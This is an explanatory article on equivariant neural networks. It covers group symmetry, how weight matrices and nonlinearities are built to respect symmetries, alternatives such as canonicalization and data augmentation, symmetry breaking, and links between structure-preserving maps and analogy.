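# Symmetry-preserving representations and abstract similarity in neural networks

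## Symmetry, structure-preserving maps and abstract similarity

Symmetry-preserving neural networks are networks whose internal workings change predictably when their input changes in a regular way, such as when a picture is rotated, a date is shifted or the symbols in a puzzle are renamed. Researchers build them, or train ordinary networks to behave like them, for image recognition, chemistry and physics. The protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 is a well-known example. Some of these researchers hope that, besides being accurate, such networks will apply what they learn in one situation to others that look different but have the same form, and that people will find their internal concepts easier to read.

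### Layers and internal representations

A neural network is a series of numerical steps called layers. Its input, such as a photograph, is a list of numbers (a vector) that records the brightness of each pixel. A layer multiplies that vector by a table of numbers, the weight matrix, adds a second vector, the bias, and passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function. One standard function replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The output of one layer is the input of the next. During training, a computer adjusts the weights and biases step by step until the final output fits the examples.

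Lim and Nelson (2023), in *What Is... an Equivariant Neural Network?*, count kn² + (k−1)n adjustable parameters in a network of k layers that are each n numbers wide. For an image with a million pixels, one unrestricted layer would need a trillion weights. Practical networks therefore restrict the weights, and symmetry offers a principled way to do so.

The vector of activations that a layer produces is the network's internal representation of the input at that layer. Most work on symmetry in networks studies how this representation changes when the input changes in a known way.

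### Symmetry, invariance and equivariance

An equilateral triangle looks the same after a 120-degree rotation. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* generalises this case by defining a symmetry as an invertible, structure-preserving map from an object to itself. A structure-preserving map keeps the relations among an object's elements, and for a triangle on paper the relevant relations are distances. If the plane is treated only as a set of points, any reshuffling of the points is a symmetry. If distances must also be preserved, the only symmetries are rotations, reflections, shifts and their combinations. In general, adding structure either reduces the set of symmetries or leaves it unchanged.

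Applying one symmetry of an object after another also gives a symmetry, doing nothing counts as a symmetry, and each symmetry has one that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set with these properties a group, provided that the bracketing of a long combination also makes no difference. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022) uses the eight rotations and reflections of a square image as its running example. Order can matter in a group. For example, a quarter turn followed by a left-right flip gives a different picture from the flip followed by the turn.

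The same eight transformations apply to a photograph of a teapot or of a cat, at any resolution. A group action is a rule that takes each transformation g in the group and each object x and gives the transformed object g·x. Applying transformations one at a time must give the same result as combining them first and applying the combination. When the objects are vectors and each transformation is a matrix, the action is called a group representation, which is unrelated to a network's internal representations. The smallest building blocks of group representations are called irreducible representations, or irreps, and they matter for the design of layers.

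A map f is invariant if the transformation makes no difference to its output: f(g·x) = f(x). A program that answers "teapot" whichever way up the photograph lies is invariant to rotation. The map is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g and every input x. In words, transforming the input and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then transforming the output.

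Lim and Nelson illustrate equivariance with a picture of a butterfly. Let f turn every coloured pixel white and leave black pixels black, and let g flip the picture top to bottom. Applying f and g in either order gives the same silhouette, so f is equivariant, even though it discards nearly everything in the picture. A map that paints the top half of the picture black is not equivariant, because flipping before painting leaves the butterfly's upper wings upside down in the lower half, whereas painting before flipping erases them.

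The g on the right of the equation acts on outputs, which may be a different kind of object from the inputs. For example, if the input is a brain scan and the output is a small matrix recording the head's orientation, a rotation moves the points of the scan and multiplies the matrix. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which g leaves the output unchanged.

Higgins and colleagues argue against making every layer invariant, even when the final answer should be, because an invariant layer discards information that another task may need. Someone counting the objects on a table can ignore their colours, but may next have to pick out the red one. Equivariant layers keep this information and still allow an invariant final answer. If H is equivariant and F is invariant, then F(H(g·x)) = F(g·H(x)) = F(H(x)), so a network can keep orientation through its equivariant layers and discard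 it at the last step.

### Abstract similarity

A teapot is still a teapot after it is rotated. No rotation or recolouring turns the solar system into an atom, yet physics teachers have long used one to explain the other. The two are alike only in how their parts are related, a likeness called abstract similarity.

Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the standard psychological account of analogy, describes a domain as a set of objects together with statements about them. A statement about one object is an attribute, such as "the sun is yellow", and a statement about two or more is a relation, such as "the planet revolves around the sun". An analogy pairs the objects of a familiar domain with those of a new one, such as the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. It then carries over relations where possible but not attributes, so the hearer concludes that the electron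 revolves around the nucleus but not that the nucleus is yellow.

Analogy differs from other comparisons in whether the matching statements describe attributes or relations. Another star system with a yellow sun and circling planets shares both attributes and relations with ours, so the likeness is literal. A sunflower shares the sun's looks but none of its relations, which Gentner calls a mere appearance match. Counting shared features would miss the difference. For example, 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, but the analogy between 3:6 and 2:4 is no better than the one between 3:6 and 200:400, because only the relation "twice as great" matters.

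People also leave out some relations when they map the solar system onto the atom. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner explains this by the systematicity principle, a preference for connected systems of relations. The difference in mass belongs to such a system because the sun and planet pull on each other with equal force, so the lighter one accelerates more and revolves around the heavier one. The same reasoning applies to the nucleus and electron, with electrical attraction in place of gravity, and temperature plays no part in either case.

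The theory assumes a description already divided into objects, attributes and relations. Gentner acknowledges that any relation could logically be rewritten as an attribute of a larger whole, and that the division is meant to follow how people construe a situation. A neural network receives pixels or text with no such division marked, so it has to find the parts before it can match them.

People are not especially good at noticing useful parallels on their own. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants wrote persuasive arguments about situations that paralleled films they had seen. Seventy percent drew on the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when only the relations matched. Nearly everyone can follow the atom analogy once a teacher has explained it, but spotting a useful parallel unprompted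 is a separate and rarer skill. Similarly, a network might encode two domains in matching form and still make no use of the match.

### Months and notes

The months and the notes of the Western chromatic scale both form a cycle of twelve. January follows December, and twelve semitone steps lead from C back to C if notes an octave apart count as the same. We can number the months from 0 (January) to 11 (December) and the notes from 0 (C) to 11 (B), then add modulo 12, so that 11 + 1 = 0.

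We want one-to-one maps φ from months to notes that send "one month later" to "one semitone up", so φ(m + 1) = φ(m) + 1 for every month m. If January goes to note b, then February must go to b + 1, March to b + 2, and in general φ(m) = b + m. After twelve steps the formula returns to b, as required. The choice of b determines the whole map, and there are twelve notes to choose from, so there are exactly 12 such maps.

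The condition can be loosened so that "one month later" corresponds to some other fixed step, say a semitones. The same reasoning gives φ(m) = b + am, but this map is not one-to-one for every a. With a = 2 the months land on only six different notes, and with a = 3 on only four. The map is one-to-one only if a shares no factor greater than 1 with 12, which leaves 1, 5, 7 and 11. Four steps and twelve starting notes give 48 maps. The four that put January on C are as follows.

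| Step | January to December |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, C♯, D, D♯, E, F, F♯, G, G♯, A, A♯, B |
| 5 | C, F, A♯, D♯, G♯, C♯, F♯, B, E, A, D, G |
| 7 | C, G, D, A, E, B, F♯, C♯, G♯, D♯, A♯, F |
| 11 | C, B, A♯, A, G♯, G, F♯, F, E, D♯, D, C♯ |

In music, the step of 7 gives the circle of fifths, and the step of 11 gives the scale played downwards. Amiot and Baroin (2015), in *Old and New Isometries between Pc sets in the Planet-4D Model*, prove the corresponding result for a cycle of any length. Peck (2011), in *A GAP Tutorial for Transformational Music Theory*, uses a computer to get the same numbers for the notes alone: 12 transpositions, 24 transformations when the scale may also run backwards, and 48 when multiplication by 5 is also allowed.

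There are as many good maps from months to notes as there are symmetries of the notes, because following one good map with any symmetry of the notes gives a good map, and every good map arises this way. In general, two domains of the same form have exactly as many correspondences as either has symmetries. A more symmetric form therefore allows more correspondences and does less to determine which elements match.

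The cyclic structure still reduces the 479,001,600 ways to pair twelve months with twelve notes to 48, or to 12 if the step is known to be one semitone. Symmetry shows that the two domains have the same form, but choosing among the remaining pairings takes outside information. If the step is known to be one semitone, a single matched pair is enough. If the step is unknown, matching January with C leaves four candidates. Learning that July goes to F♯ rules out none of them, since July is matched with F♯ in every row of the table, but learning where February goes leaves only one.

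More structure would also narrow the choice. Seven months have 31 days and five are shorter, and a piano has seven white keys and five black ones per octave. If long months must land on white keys, only two of the 48 maps remain: one starts with January on F and climbs by semitones, and the other starts on B and descends. This exact fit is a coincidence, because the calendar has no connection to the keyboard. An exact match of form is weak evidence of a real connection unless the matching relations also help explain something, as Gentner's systematicity principle requires.

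### Three kinds of symmetry

The literature uses "symmetry" for at least three things, and an experiment on one of them is often cited in support of another.

Geometric symmetry concerns transformations of the input in space, such as rotating an image or a molecule. The programmer knows beforehand what the transformations are and how each acts on the data. Lim and Nelson give the example of the centre of mass of several equal weights. If all the weights are rotated about a fixed point, the centre of mass rotates with them, however they are arranged.

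In the same example, renumbering the weights leaves the centre of mass where it was. This is a different sort of symmetry, since nothing has moved. Relabelling symmetry is the symbolic version, in which a rule or puzzle stays the same when someone renames its symbols consistently. A sudoku with every 3 changed to a 7 and every 7 to a 3 is the same puzzle, and the nine digits can be renamed in 362,880 ways. Renaming symbols is easy to confuse with reordering items, because both are permutations. In the sequence red, blue, red, swapping the last two items gives red, red, blue, which is a new pattern. Replacing red with green throughout gives green, blue, green, which has the same pattern as the original. Higgins and colleagues note that attention, the central operation in modern language models, is equivariant to permutations of its input items. That property concerns order, and does not by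 itself make a model treat a pattern the same way when its symbols are renamed.

Maps between whole domains, such as solar system to atom or months to notes, are not symmetries, because a symmetry takes an object to itself. Some of them are still equivariant. If g means "one step forward" in both cycles, the twelve maps that match a step of one month to a step of one semitone are exactly the one-to-one equivariant maps from months to notes. The designer of a rotation-equivariant image network specifies how g acts on the input and output, whereas with months and notes the match between the two kinds of step has to be discovered. Most analogies are looser still. They drop attributes, keep only some relations, and often cannot be reversed without loss, whereas every transformation in a group has an inverse. Category theory offers a more general structure-preserving map, the functor, which does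 not have to be invertible.

### The case for the programme, and three claims to test

Higgins, Racanière and Rezende of DeepMind make a broad case for symmetry as the guide to good internal representations. They start from Noether's theorem in physics, which ties each conservation law to a continuous symmetry. Energy, for example, is conserved because the laws of nature do not change over time. They then argue that intelligence evolved in the physical world and the tasks people care about take place there, so an internal representation organised around the world's transformations should serve many tasks at once. The argument is plausible for position, size and lighting, but much weaker for the renaming of symbols, which physics does not describe, and weaker still for analogies between domains.

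The machine-learning researcher Erik Bekkers takes a similar premise further. Bekkers holds that nearly all data is rooted in the physical world, and that equivariant networks can be seen as producing "neural ideograms", the subject of the invited talk *Neural Ideograms and Equivariant Representation Learning* (2022). A pictogram depicts a thing, while an ideogram stands for an idea. The abstract of a later talk at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, *Grounded Representation Learning Through Equivariant Deep Learning*, describes networks whose hidden units hold geometric objects instead of plain lists of numbers. It suggests that these objects can serve as symbols for both literal shapes and abstract concepts. The application it describes is generating molecules. Molecules are literal shapes, so success there supports using the symbols as pictograms, but their use as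 ideograms remains to be shown.

Arguments of this sort combine three claims that need separate evidence.

The first claim is that a network can have the structure at all. This is the easiest to check, by running the network on a transformed input and comparing the result with the transformed output for the original input. A designer can also guarantee the structure by using only equivariant layers, because a chain of equivariant layers is itself equivariant.

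The second claim is that having the structure improves transfer or abstraction, where transfer means success on a new domain or range of inputs because of what the network learned on another. Part of this follows from the definition of equivariance. If an equivariant network gives two styles of the letter A the same internal representation, it must also give the rotated versions matching representations, even if it never saw a rotated A. This benefit extends only to transformed copies of what the network already handles, and only when the task really has the symmetry. A digit reader that is invariant to half turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* illustrates a limit of the method with the task of labelling pictures. Swapping two pictures of cats and leaving all other pictures alone is a symmetry of this task, and anyone who knew every such symmetry would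 need only one labelled example per category. But knowing them all requires already knowing which pictures show cats, so the useful symmetries are the few that people can identify in advance.

The third claim is that the structure yields concepts a person can interpret. These usually take the form of a disentangled representation, in which each part responds to only one kind of change in the world, such as a change in an object's size or position. Higgins and colleagues cite evidence that brains do something similar. When single neurons in the face-processing areas of monkeys were compared with the units of a disentangling network, many matched one to one, and the activity of twelve neurons was enough to reconstruct faces the monkeys had viewed. In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, Bernardi and colleagues also found the geometry that a disentangled code should have, and it correlated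 with success on the task. But the variables were not aligned with individual neurons, so a researcher examining one neuron at a time would have seen a mixture of them.

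## How a layer is built to respect a symmetry

Designers usually make a network equivariant one layer at a time. A symmetry restricts the layer's weight matrix, bias and nonlinear function, and the restriction on the weight matrix is a single equation.

### The condition on the weight matrix

Suppose a transformation g turns the layer's input x into ρ_in(g)x. Here ρ_in is a group representation, so it supplies one matrix for each transformation. The designer also picks a group representation ρ_out, which determines how the output should change under the same transformations. If W is the weight matrix, equivariance requires Wρ_in(g)x = ρ_out(g)Wx. This must hold for every input x, so the matrices themselves must be equal:

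Wρ_in(g) = ρ_out(g)W for every g.

The equation is linear in W, so adding two solutions, or multiplying one by a number, gives another solution. Every permitted weight matrix is therefore a linear combination of a few basis matrices. A computer can find these basis matrices before training starts, and training then adjusts only the coefficients.

A group may contain an enormous number of transformations, but a few of them are enough to check. If W satisfies the condition for g and for h, then

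Wρ_in(gh) = Wρ_in(g)ρ_in(h) = ρ_out(g)Wρ_in(h) = ρ_out(g)ρ_out(h)W = ρ_out(gh)W,

so it also satisfies the condition for the combination gh. It is enough to check a set of generators, meaning transformations that produce all the others when combined. The group of Rubik's cube moves has about 4 × 10¹⁹ elements but only six generators. Finzi, Welling and Wilson (2021), in *A Practical Method for Constructing Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons for Arbitrary Matrix Groups*, prove a similar result for continuous groups such as rotations, with infinitesimal rotations as generators, and give an algorithm that computes the basis matrices.

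### Four readings on a ring

Suppose four sensors around a ring give readings (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃). Let S be the matrix that moves every reading one place along, giving (x₃, x₀, x₁, x₂). The group consists of the shifts by zero, one, two and three places, and S generates all of them. If the output also has four numbers that should shift in the same way, the layer's weight matrix W must satisfy WS = SW.

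Multiplying W by S on the right moves its columns one place to the left, and multiplying by S on the left moves its rows one place down. For the two results to agree, each weight must equal the one diagonally below and to the right of it, wrapping around at the edges. The matrix must therefore look like this:

```
a  d  c  b
b  a  d  c
c  b  a  d
d  c  b  a
```

Such a matrix is called circulant, and it has 4 free weights instead of the 16 in an unrestricted matrix. Each output applies the same weights to the readings, shifted to its own position, so the layer is a convolution on a ring. The bias must not change under a shift, so its four entries must be equal. Convolutional image networks also compute each output from only a small neighbourhood of pixels, but Finzi and colleagues point out that this restriction does not follow from the symmetry.

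### Fourier patterns, irreps and Schur's lemma

Four patterns of readings make the structure of W easier to see:

- u = (1, 1, 1, 1), which a shift leaves alone;
- v = (1, −1, 1, −1), which a shift multiplies by −1;
- p = (1, 0, −1, 0) and q = (0, 1, 0, −1), where a shift turns p into q and q into −p.

These are the Fourier patterns for four points: a constant, the fastest possible oscillation, and the cosine and sine of a single wave around the ring. Every set of readings is a sum of multiples of them in exactly one way. Multiplying out gives

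Wu = (a + b + c + d)u,
Wv = (a − b + c − d)v,
Wp = (a − c)p + (b − d)q,
Wq = −(b − d)p + (a − c)q.

If we allow complex numbers, we can replace p and q with p + iq and p − iq, which W multiplies by (a − c) − i(b − d) and (a − c) + i(b − d) respectively. In the basis made up of these two and u and v, W is diagonal. For example, suppose each output is half its own reading plus a quarter of each neighbour's, so that a = ½, b = d = ¼ and c = 0. This layer smooths the readings, keeping u unchanged, halving p and q, and setting v to zero.

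One change of basis, the discrete Fourier transform, diagonalizes every circulant matrix. *Discovering Transforms* (2018) derives the transform from this property.

The patterns also illustrate irreducible representations, or irreps. Shifts send multiples of u to multiples of u, and multiples of v to multiples of v. A shift by one position rotates the plane of combinations of p and q by 90 degrees, so no line in that plane maps to itself. Each of these three spaces is closed under the group and contains no smaller closed space except the zero vector, so each carries an irrep. Over the complex numbers, the plane splits into two lines, giving four irreps in total.

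Schur's lemma generalises what happened to W. An equivariant linear map between two different irreps must be zero, and over the complex numbers an equivariant linear map from an irrep to itself can only multiply by a number. To prove this, suppose Wx = 0. Then Wρ_in(g)x = ρ_out(g)Wx = 0, so the inputs that W sends to zero form a closed space. An irrep has no closed spaces except zero and the whole, so W either sends everything to zero or sends only zero to zero. The outputs of W also form a closed space, so a nonzero W reaches the whole output irrep, and the two irreps are the same up to a change of basis. If W maps an irrep to itself, then over the complex numbers there is always a number λ and a nonzero vector x with Wx = λx. The map W − λI is equivariant and sends x to zero, so by the argument above it sends everything to zero, and W = λI.

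There are some exceptions over the real numbers. On the plane of p and q, W can rotate as well as stretch, which takes two free numbers, a − c and b − d. The total for the ring is therefore 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, as before. *Revisiting Multi-Permutation Equivariance through the Lens of Irreducible Representations* (2024) notes that real irreps of this kind have two or four free numbers.

When an internal representation contains several copies of the same irrep, W can mix the copies. Suppose a layer takes in 30 three-dimensional arrows and puts out 20, all of which should turn when the input turns. An unrestricted matrix from 90 numbers to 60 would have 5,400 weights. Schur's lemma leaves 600, because each output arrow must be a weighted sum of the input arrows. *PolarAdamW* (2026) states generally that the trainable weights of an equivariant linear layer are exactly the matrices that mix copies.

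The choice of irreps for each layer can make a task impossible. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) explains that if a middle layer has no copy of an irrep that the output requires, the corresponding channel becomes zero and no later weights can recover it.

### Group convolution for quarter turns

In an ordinary convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides over the image, and at each position the layer computes the weighted sum of the pixels underneath. Shifting the image shifts the output, but rotating the image does not simply rotate the output, because a filter that responds to vertical edges does not respond to them once a quarter turn has made them horizontal. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, solved this for quarter turns by applying every filter in all four orientations.

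Their first layer lifts the image, turning one grid of pixels into four grids of responses, one for each orientation of the filter. Take a 3×3 patch with rows 1 1 1, 1 0 0 and 0 0 0, and a filter with ones in its top row and zeros elsewhere. The upright filter adds up the top row of the patch. After anticlockwise turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, it adds up the left column, the bottom row and the right column, so the four responses are (3, 2, 0, 1). Turning the patch anticlockwise by 90 degrees gives the rows 1 0 0, 1 0 0 and 1 1 0. The responses become (1, 3, 2, 0), which are the old responses shifted one place, as on the ring of sensors. When a whole image is turned, each grid of responses also turns in the plane as it moves to the next orientation.

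Later layers convolve over position and orientation together. A filter now has four slices, one for each incoming orientation. To compute the output for a given orientation, the layer turns every slice by that angle and also moves the slices the same number of steps along the orientation axis. If h and g stand for combinations of a shift and a quarter turn, f for the incoming responses and ψ for the filter, the output is

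[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h).

Transforming the incoming responses by u replaces f(h) with f(u⁻¹h). If we substitute h = uk, then k runs through the group once as h does, and the sum becomes Σ_k f(k) ψ(g⁻¹uk) = [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g), which is the original output transformed by u. The proof uses only the properties of a group, so it works for any finite group. When the group contains only shifts, the formula gives ordinary convolution.

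Such a filter detects features in a particular relative position and orientation. For example, a filter for an eye above a mouth would also match the face lying on its side, but not an upright eye above a sideways mouth. If an earlier layer had discarded orientation, the filter could not distinguish these two cases. Cohen and Welling therefore kept the orientation channels until the last convolution and then took the largest of the four responses at each position, so (3, 2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 2, 0) both give 3. When they instead discarded orientation after every layer, the error rate on rotated handwritten digits rose from 2.28 to 3.21 percent.

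Each filter now has four slices, so halving the number of filters in every layer keeps the number of weights about the same, even with the extra channels. To compute its output, the layer rotates the filters and then runs an ordinary convolution.

Cohen and Welling end by hoping that this kind of structure could help networks detect "abstract similarities between superficially different concepts". Their experiments covered rotated digits and small photographs, so they don't provide evidence about concepts.

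A layer can have one channel per orientation only if the set of orientations is finite. To handle rotations by any angle, steerable networks store features at each pixel that transform under irreps, such as an arrow that turns with the image. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (Weiler and Cesa, 2019) derives the permitted filters for rotations and reflections of the plane. The symmetry restricts how the weights can vary with angle around the filter's centre, but how they vary with distance from it is learned freely.

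### Nonlinear functions

ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each number separately. If the group only moves numbers to different positions, as on the ring or in a group convolution, ReLU is equivariant, because applying it before or after the move gives the same result.

ReLU breaks equivariance when the group changes the numbers themselves. ReLU leaves an arrow with coordinates (1, 1) unchanged, and a quarter turn anticlockwise then gives (−1, 1). If the turn comes first, ReLU changes (−1, 1) to (0, 1). The same problem can occur with a single number. If a reflection changes 2 into −2, ReLU then gives 0, although equivariance requires −2.

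One replacement changes only an arrow's length. *3D Steerable CNNs* (2018) describes a version that subtracts a learned amount from the length, down to a minimum of zero, and keeps the direction. With a learned amount of 1, the arrow (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (2.4, 3.2), of length 4. Rotation does not affect length, so rotating the arrow before or after this step gives the same result. A gated nonlinearity instead multiplies the arrow by a factor computed from invariant quantities, and it performed better in practice in the same paper.

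Finzi and colleagues prove that a network made only of equivariant linear layers and gates cannot approximate every equivariant function, because it cannot combine two vectors in the same layer, for instance by taking their dot product. They therefore add a layer that multiplies pairs of features in ways that preserve equivariance.

Another option converts irreps into values at sample points around the circle, applies an ordinary function to the values and converts back. This is usually approximate, because a sharp function such as ReLU creates higher frequencies than the network stores. *Nonlinearities in Steerable SO(2)-Equivariant CNNs* (Franzen and Wand, 2021) makes the method exact for polynomials, which create only a limited range of new frequencies, and approximates other functions with adjustable accuracy.

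The new frequencies are also useful because they let information pass between irreps, which Schur's lemma forbids in a linear layer. On the ring, ReLU turns the wave p = (1, 0, −1, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0), which equals ¼u + ¼v + ½p. This adds a constant, u, and a fast oscillation, v, and the operation still commutes with shifts. *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory* (2024) shows that Schur's lemma fails in general for piecewise linear equivariant functions like this one. Equivariance still rules out some transfers between irreps. For example, no equivariant function can turn v into p, because two shifts leave v unchanged but flip the sign of p.

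### Stacking layers

If two layers are equivariant, then f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x)), so a chain of equivariant layers of any length is equivariant. The only requirement is that the group acts on each layer's output in the same way as it acts on the next layer's input.

An equivariant network need not be made of equivariant layers. Any equivariant matrix W can be written as the product of WA⁻¹ and A, where A is any invertible matrix, and neither factor need be equivariant. *Geometry of Linear Neural Networks* (2023) points out that we can ask whether the inner layers of such a network are equivariant only after specifying how the group acts on the internal representation. A trained network can therefore respect a symmetry as a whole while its inner layers show no obvious sign of it.

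### Other routes to the same property

Equivariant layers must be designed separately for each group, so researchers have looked for ways to use an ordinary network instead. Two of these methods can achieve exact equivariance.

Canonicalization puts every input in a standard pose before the network processes it. A rule finds the transformation h(x) that takes the standard pose to x. The method undoes h(x), runs the network f, and applies h(x) to the output, giving h(x)·f(h(x)⁻¹·x). If the rule satisfies h(g·x) = g·h(x), the procedure is exactly equivariant whatever f does. On the ring, the rule could shift the readings until the largest comes first.

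The weakness is that a small change in the readings can make the standard pose jump. The readings (5, 1, 4.9, 2) are already in standard pose. If they change slightly to (4.9, 1, 5, 2), the third reading becomes the largest, and the network receives (5, 2, 4.9, 1), with the 1 and the 2 swapped. Weiler writes in *Equivariant & Coordinate Independent Convolutional Neural Networks* that a continuous choice of standard pose is topologically impossible.

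Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, apply the idea separately to each atom of a molecule. Their method predicts a set of axes for each atom, which turn with the molecule, and describes the atom's surroundings relative to those axes. These descriptions do not change when the molecule turns, so an ordinary network can process them. When one atom passes information about directions to another, the method converts it from the sender's axes to the receiver's. The method is exactly equivariant, and it ran four to five times as fast as a widely used network with built-in equivariant layers.

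Averaging runs the network on every transformed copy of the input, undoes each transformation on the output, and takes the mean:

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹·f(g·x),

where |G| is the number of transformations. Transforming x only changes the order of the terms and moves the transformation to the front, so F is exactly equivariant. If f is an arbitrary 4×4 matrix acting on the ring, averaging replaces each weight with the mean of the weights along its wrapped diagonal, which gives a circulant matrix. The cost is one run of the network per transformation. That is cheap for four rotations, but ten colours can be renamed in 3,628,800 ways. Averaging over a random sample is affordable but only approximate.

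Data augmentation leaves the network unrestricted and changes the training examples. The trainer applies a random transformation to each input and, if the task is equivariant, the matching transformation to the correct answer. On the ring, the pair (x, y) might become (Sx, Sy). Augmentation works with any network and any transformation that can be programmed, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will respect the symmetry on new inputs. Cohen and Welling found that augmentation still helped their networks with built-in symmetry when the added transformations came from outside the built-in group.

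A penalty in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, makes the symmetry an explicit goal. To the usual measure of error the trainer adds

λ · (average size of f(g·x) − g·f(x))²

over sampled inputs and transformations. The penalty does not require correct answers, so unlabelled data will do. A large λ favours symmetry over fitting the data and a small λ does the reverse. The result is approximate, because training rarely brings the penalty to zero and measures it only on the samples. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) applies an adjustable version of the condition to the weight matrix itself.

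Weiler lists slower training, less robustness and worse final performance as the drawbacks of augmentation. But Gerhartz and colleagues found that augmentation gave lower errors than their exact method when training sets were small.

### Pixels and imperfect symmetries

A layer that is exactly equivariant in theory may be only approximately equivariant on a computer. A quarter turn maps a square grid of pixels onto itself, but a 45-degree turn moves the corners of a 3×3 filter to points between pixels, where the program has to estimate values from the neighbours. Weiler and Cesa note that only quarter turns, flips and their combinations are exact on a square grid. Coarse sampling causes a further error. A pattern that repeats five times around a circle has the same values at four evenly spaced pixels as one that repeats once, so Weiler and Cesa discard the patterns that repeat many times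 near the centre of each filter.

Equivariance is not always exact, even for shifts. *HexaConv* (2018) notes that ordinary convolution is exactly equivariant to shifts only on an infinite plane, and real images have edges. Many networks also shrink their internal representations by keeping every second value. This turns (0, 1, 0, 1) into (0, 0), but turns the same values shifted by one place, (1, 0, 1, 0), into (1, 1). Only shifts by an even number of places are then sure to produce a matching shift in the output.

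Some tasks have only part of the symmetry. Photographs contain edges in every direction, but trees and people mostly stand upright. Weiler and Cesa handle this by requiring equivariance to rotations and reflections in the early layers and only to left-right reflections later. The later weight matrices then have to satisfy the condition for fewer transformations, so they are less constrained.

### Symmetric inputs and the choice of one answer

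One limit remains even with perfect arithmetic and a perfect symmetry. Suppose g leaves the input unchanged, so that g·x = x. For any equivariant f,

f(x) = f(g·x) = g·f(x),

so g leaves the output unchanged too. The output has at least as much symmetry as the input.

Suppose the four sensors are four identical seats around a table, and the network has to pick one seat to serve first. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the desired output is something like (1, 0, 0, 0). Every shift leaves this input unchanged, so an equivariant network must output four equal numbers, regardless of its size or training. If the training examples pick each seat equally often, the output with the smallest squared error is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which doesn't pick any seat. With two occupied seats facing each other, (1, 0, 1, 0), the output must have the form (r, s, r, s), so the network still cannot choose between them. A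 canonicalization rule that breaks ties arbitrarily can choose, but it is not equivariant on these inputs.

*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) distinguishes explicit from spontaneous symmetry breaking. In the explicit case, the situation was never symmetric, for example because one seat is nearer the kitchen and the data omit this. The gradient of the loss can then reveal what kind of extra input is missing, as Hannah Lawrence, YuQing Xie and Tess Smidt explain in a survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023). In the spontaneous case, the situation is symmetric but has several equally good, less symmetric outcomes, as in magnetism. The network should then represent the whole set of outcomes, from which a separate step can choose one.

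A network can also add unwanted symmetry. If a layer on the ring stores only multiples of u and v, every internal representation is unchanged by two shifts. The inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) then get the same representation, and no later layer can separate them. According to *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026), a layer can avoid this only if its output space contains objects with every kind of symmetry that occurs among the inputs.

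The limit also applies to matching domains. Suppose a network receives the cycle of months and the cycle of notes, with no month or note marked, and has to output one of the 12 maps that send "one month later" to "one semitone up". Moving every note up a semitone leaves the input the same but changes each map into another, so a network that is equivariant to these shifts cannot return a single map. It can return all 12, or it can return one if the input also includes a matched pair, such as January with C.

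## What built-in symmetry gains in data, compute and accuracy

The orbit of an input is the set of all its transformed copies. On the ring of four sensors, the orbit of the readings (5, 1, 4, 2) consists of those readings and their three shifts. An equivariant layer that gives the right output for one of them gives the right output for all four, so it needs only one of them as a training example.

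Suppose the correct outputs come from an unknown 4×4 circulant matrix, with no noise. Each example supplies four equations, one per output. An unrestricted layer has 16 weights, so it needs four examples to determine them. A circulant layer has only 4 weights, so one example is enough if its readings contain all the Fourier patterns, as (5, 1, 4, 2) does. The example (1, 1, 1, 1) is unchanged by every cyclic shift and determines only the sum of the four weights.

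### A theorem for linear models

Real data contain noise, and an ordinary network might learn the symmetry from the examples. Earlier theory had only bounded the worst case, so it did not show whether building in the symmetry helps on a typical problem. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) calculated the average gain exactly for linear models in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*.

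Their theorem makes several assumptions. Each input is a vector of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. The output has k numbers and equals an equivariant linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ². The group is compact, as all finite groups and the group of rotations are, and it acts by matrices that preserve length. One learner fits an unrestricted matrix to n examples by least squares and takes the smallest solution if several fit equally well. The other averages that matrix over the group, which makes it equivariant. The expected reduction in test error is

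σ² · r(n, d) · (dk − m) + E(n, d).

Here dk is the number of weights in the unrestricted matrix and m is the number of free weights in an equivariant one. The factor r equals 1/(n − d − 1) if n is greater than d + 1, and n/(d(d − n − 1)) if n is less than d − 1. For n from d − 1 to d + 1, r is infinite because noise makes the average error of least squares infinite. The last term, E, is the gain that would remain without noise. It is never negative, and is zero once n reaches d.

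On the ring, d, k and m are all 4, so dk − m is 12. With 25 examples, r is 1/20 and the gain is 0.6σ². The unrestricted matrix has an error of 0.8σ² beyond the unavoidable noise, so averaging removes three quarters of this excess error. More data reduces the gain but doesn't change the proportion removed. With 105 examples, the gain falls to 0.12σ², which is still three quarters of the excess error.

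The theorem covers only linear models and tasks that have the symmetry exactly. Its unrestricted learner is also trained without data augmentation, the main practical alternative to built-in symmetry.

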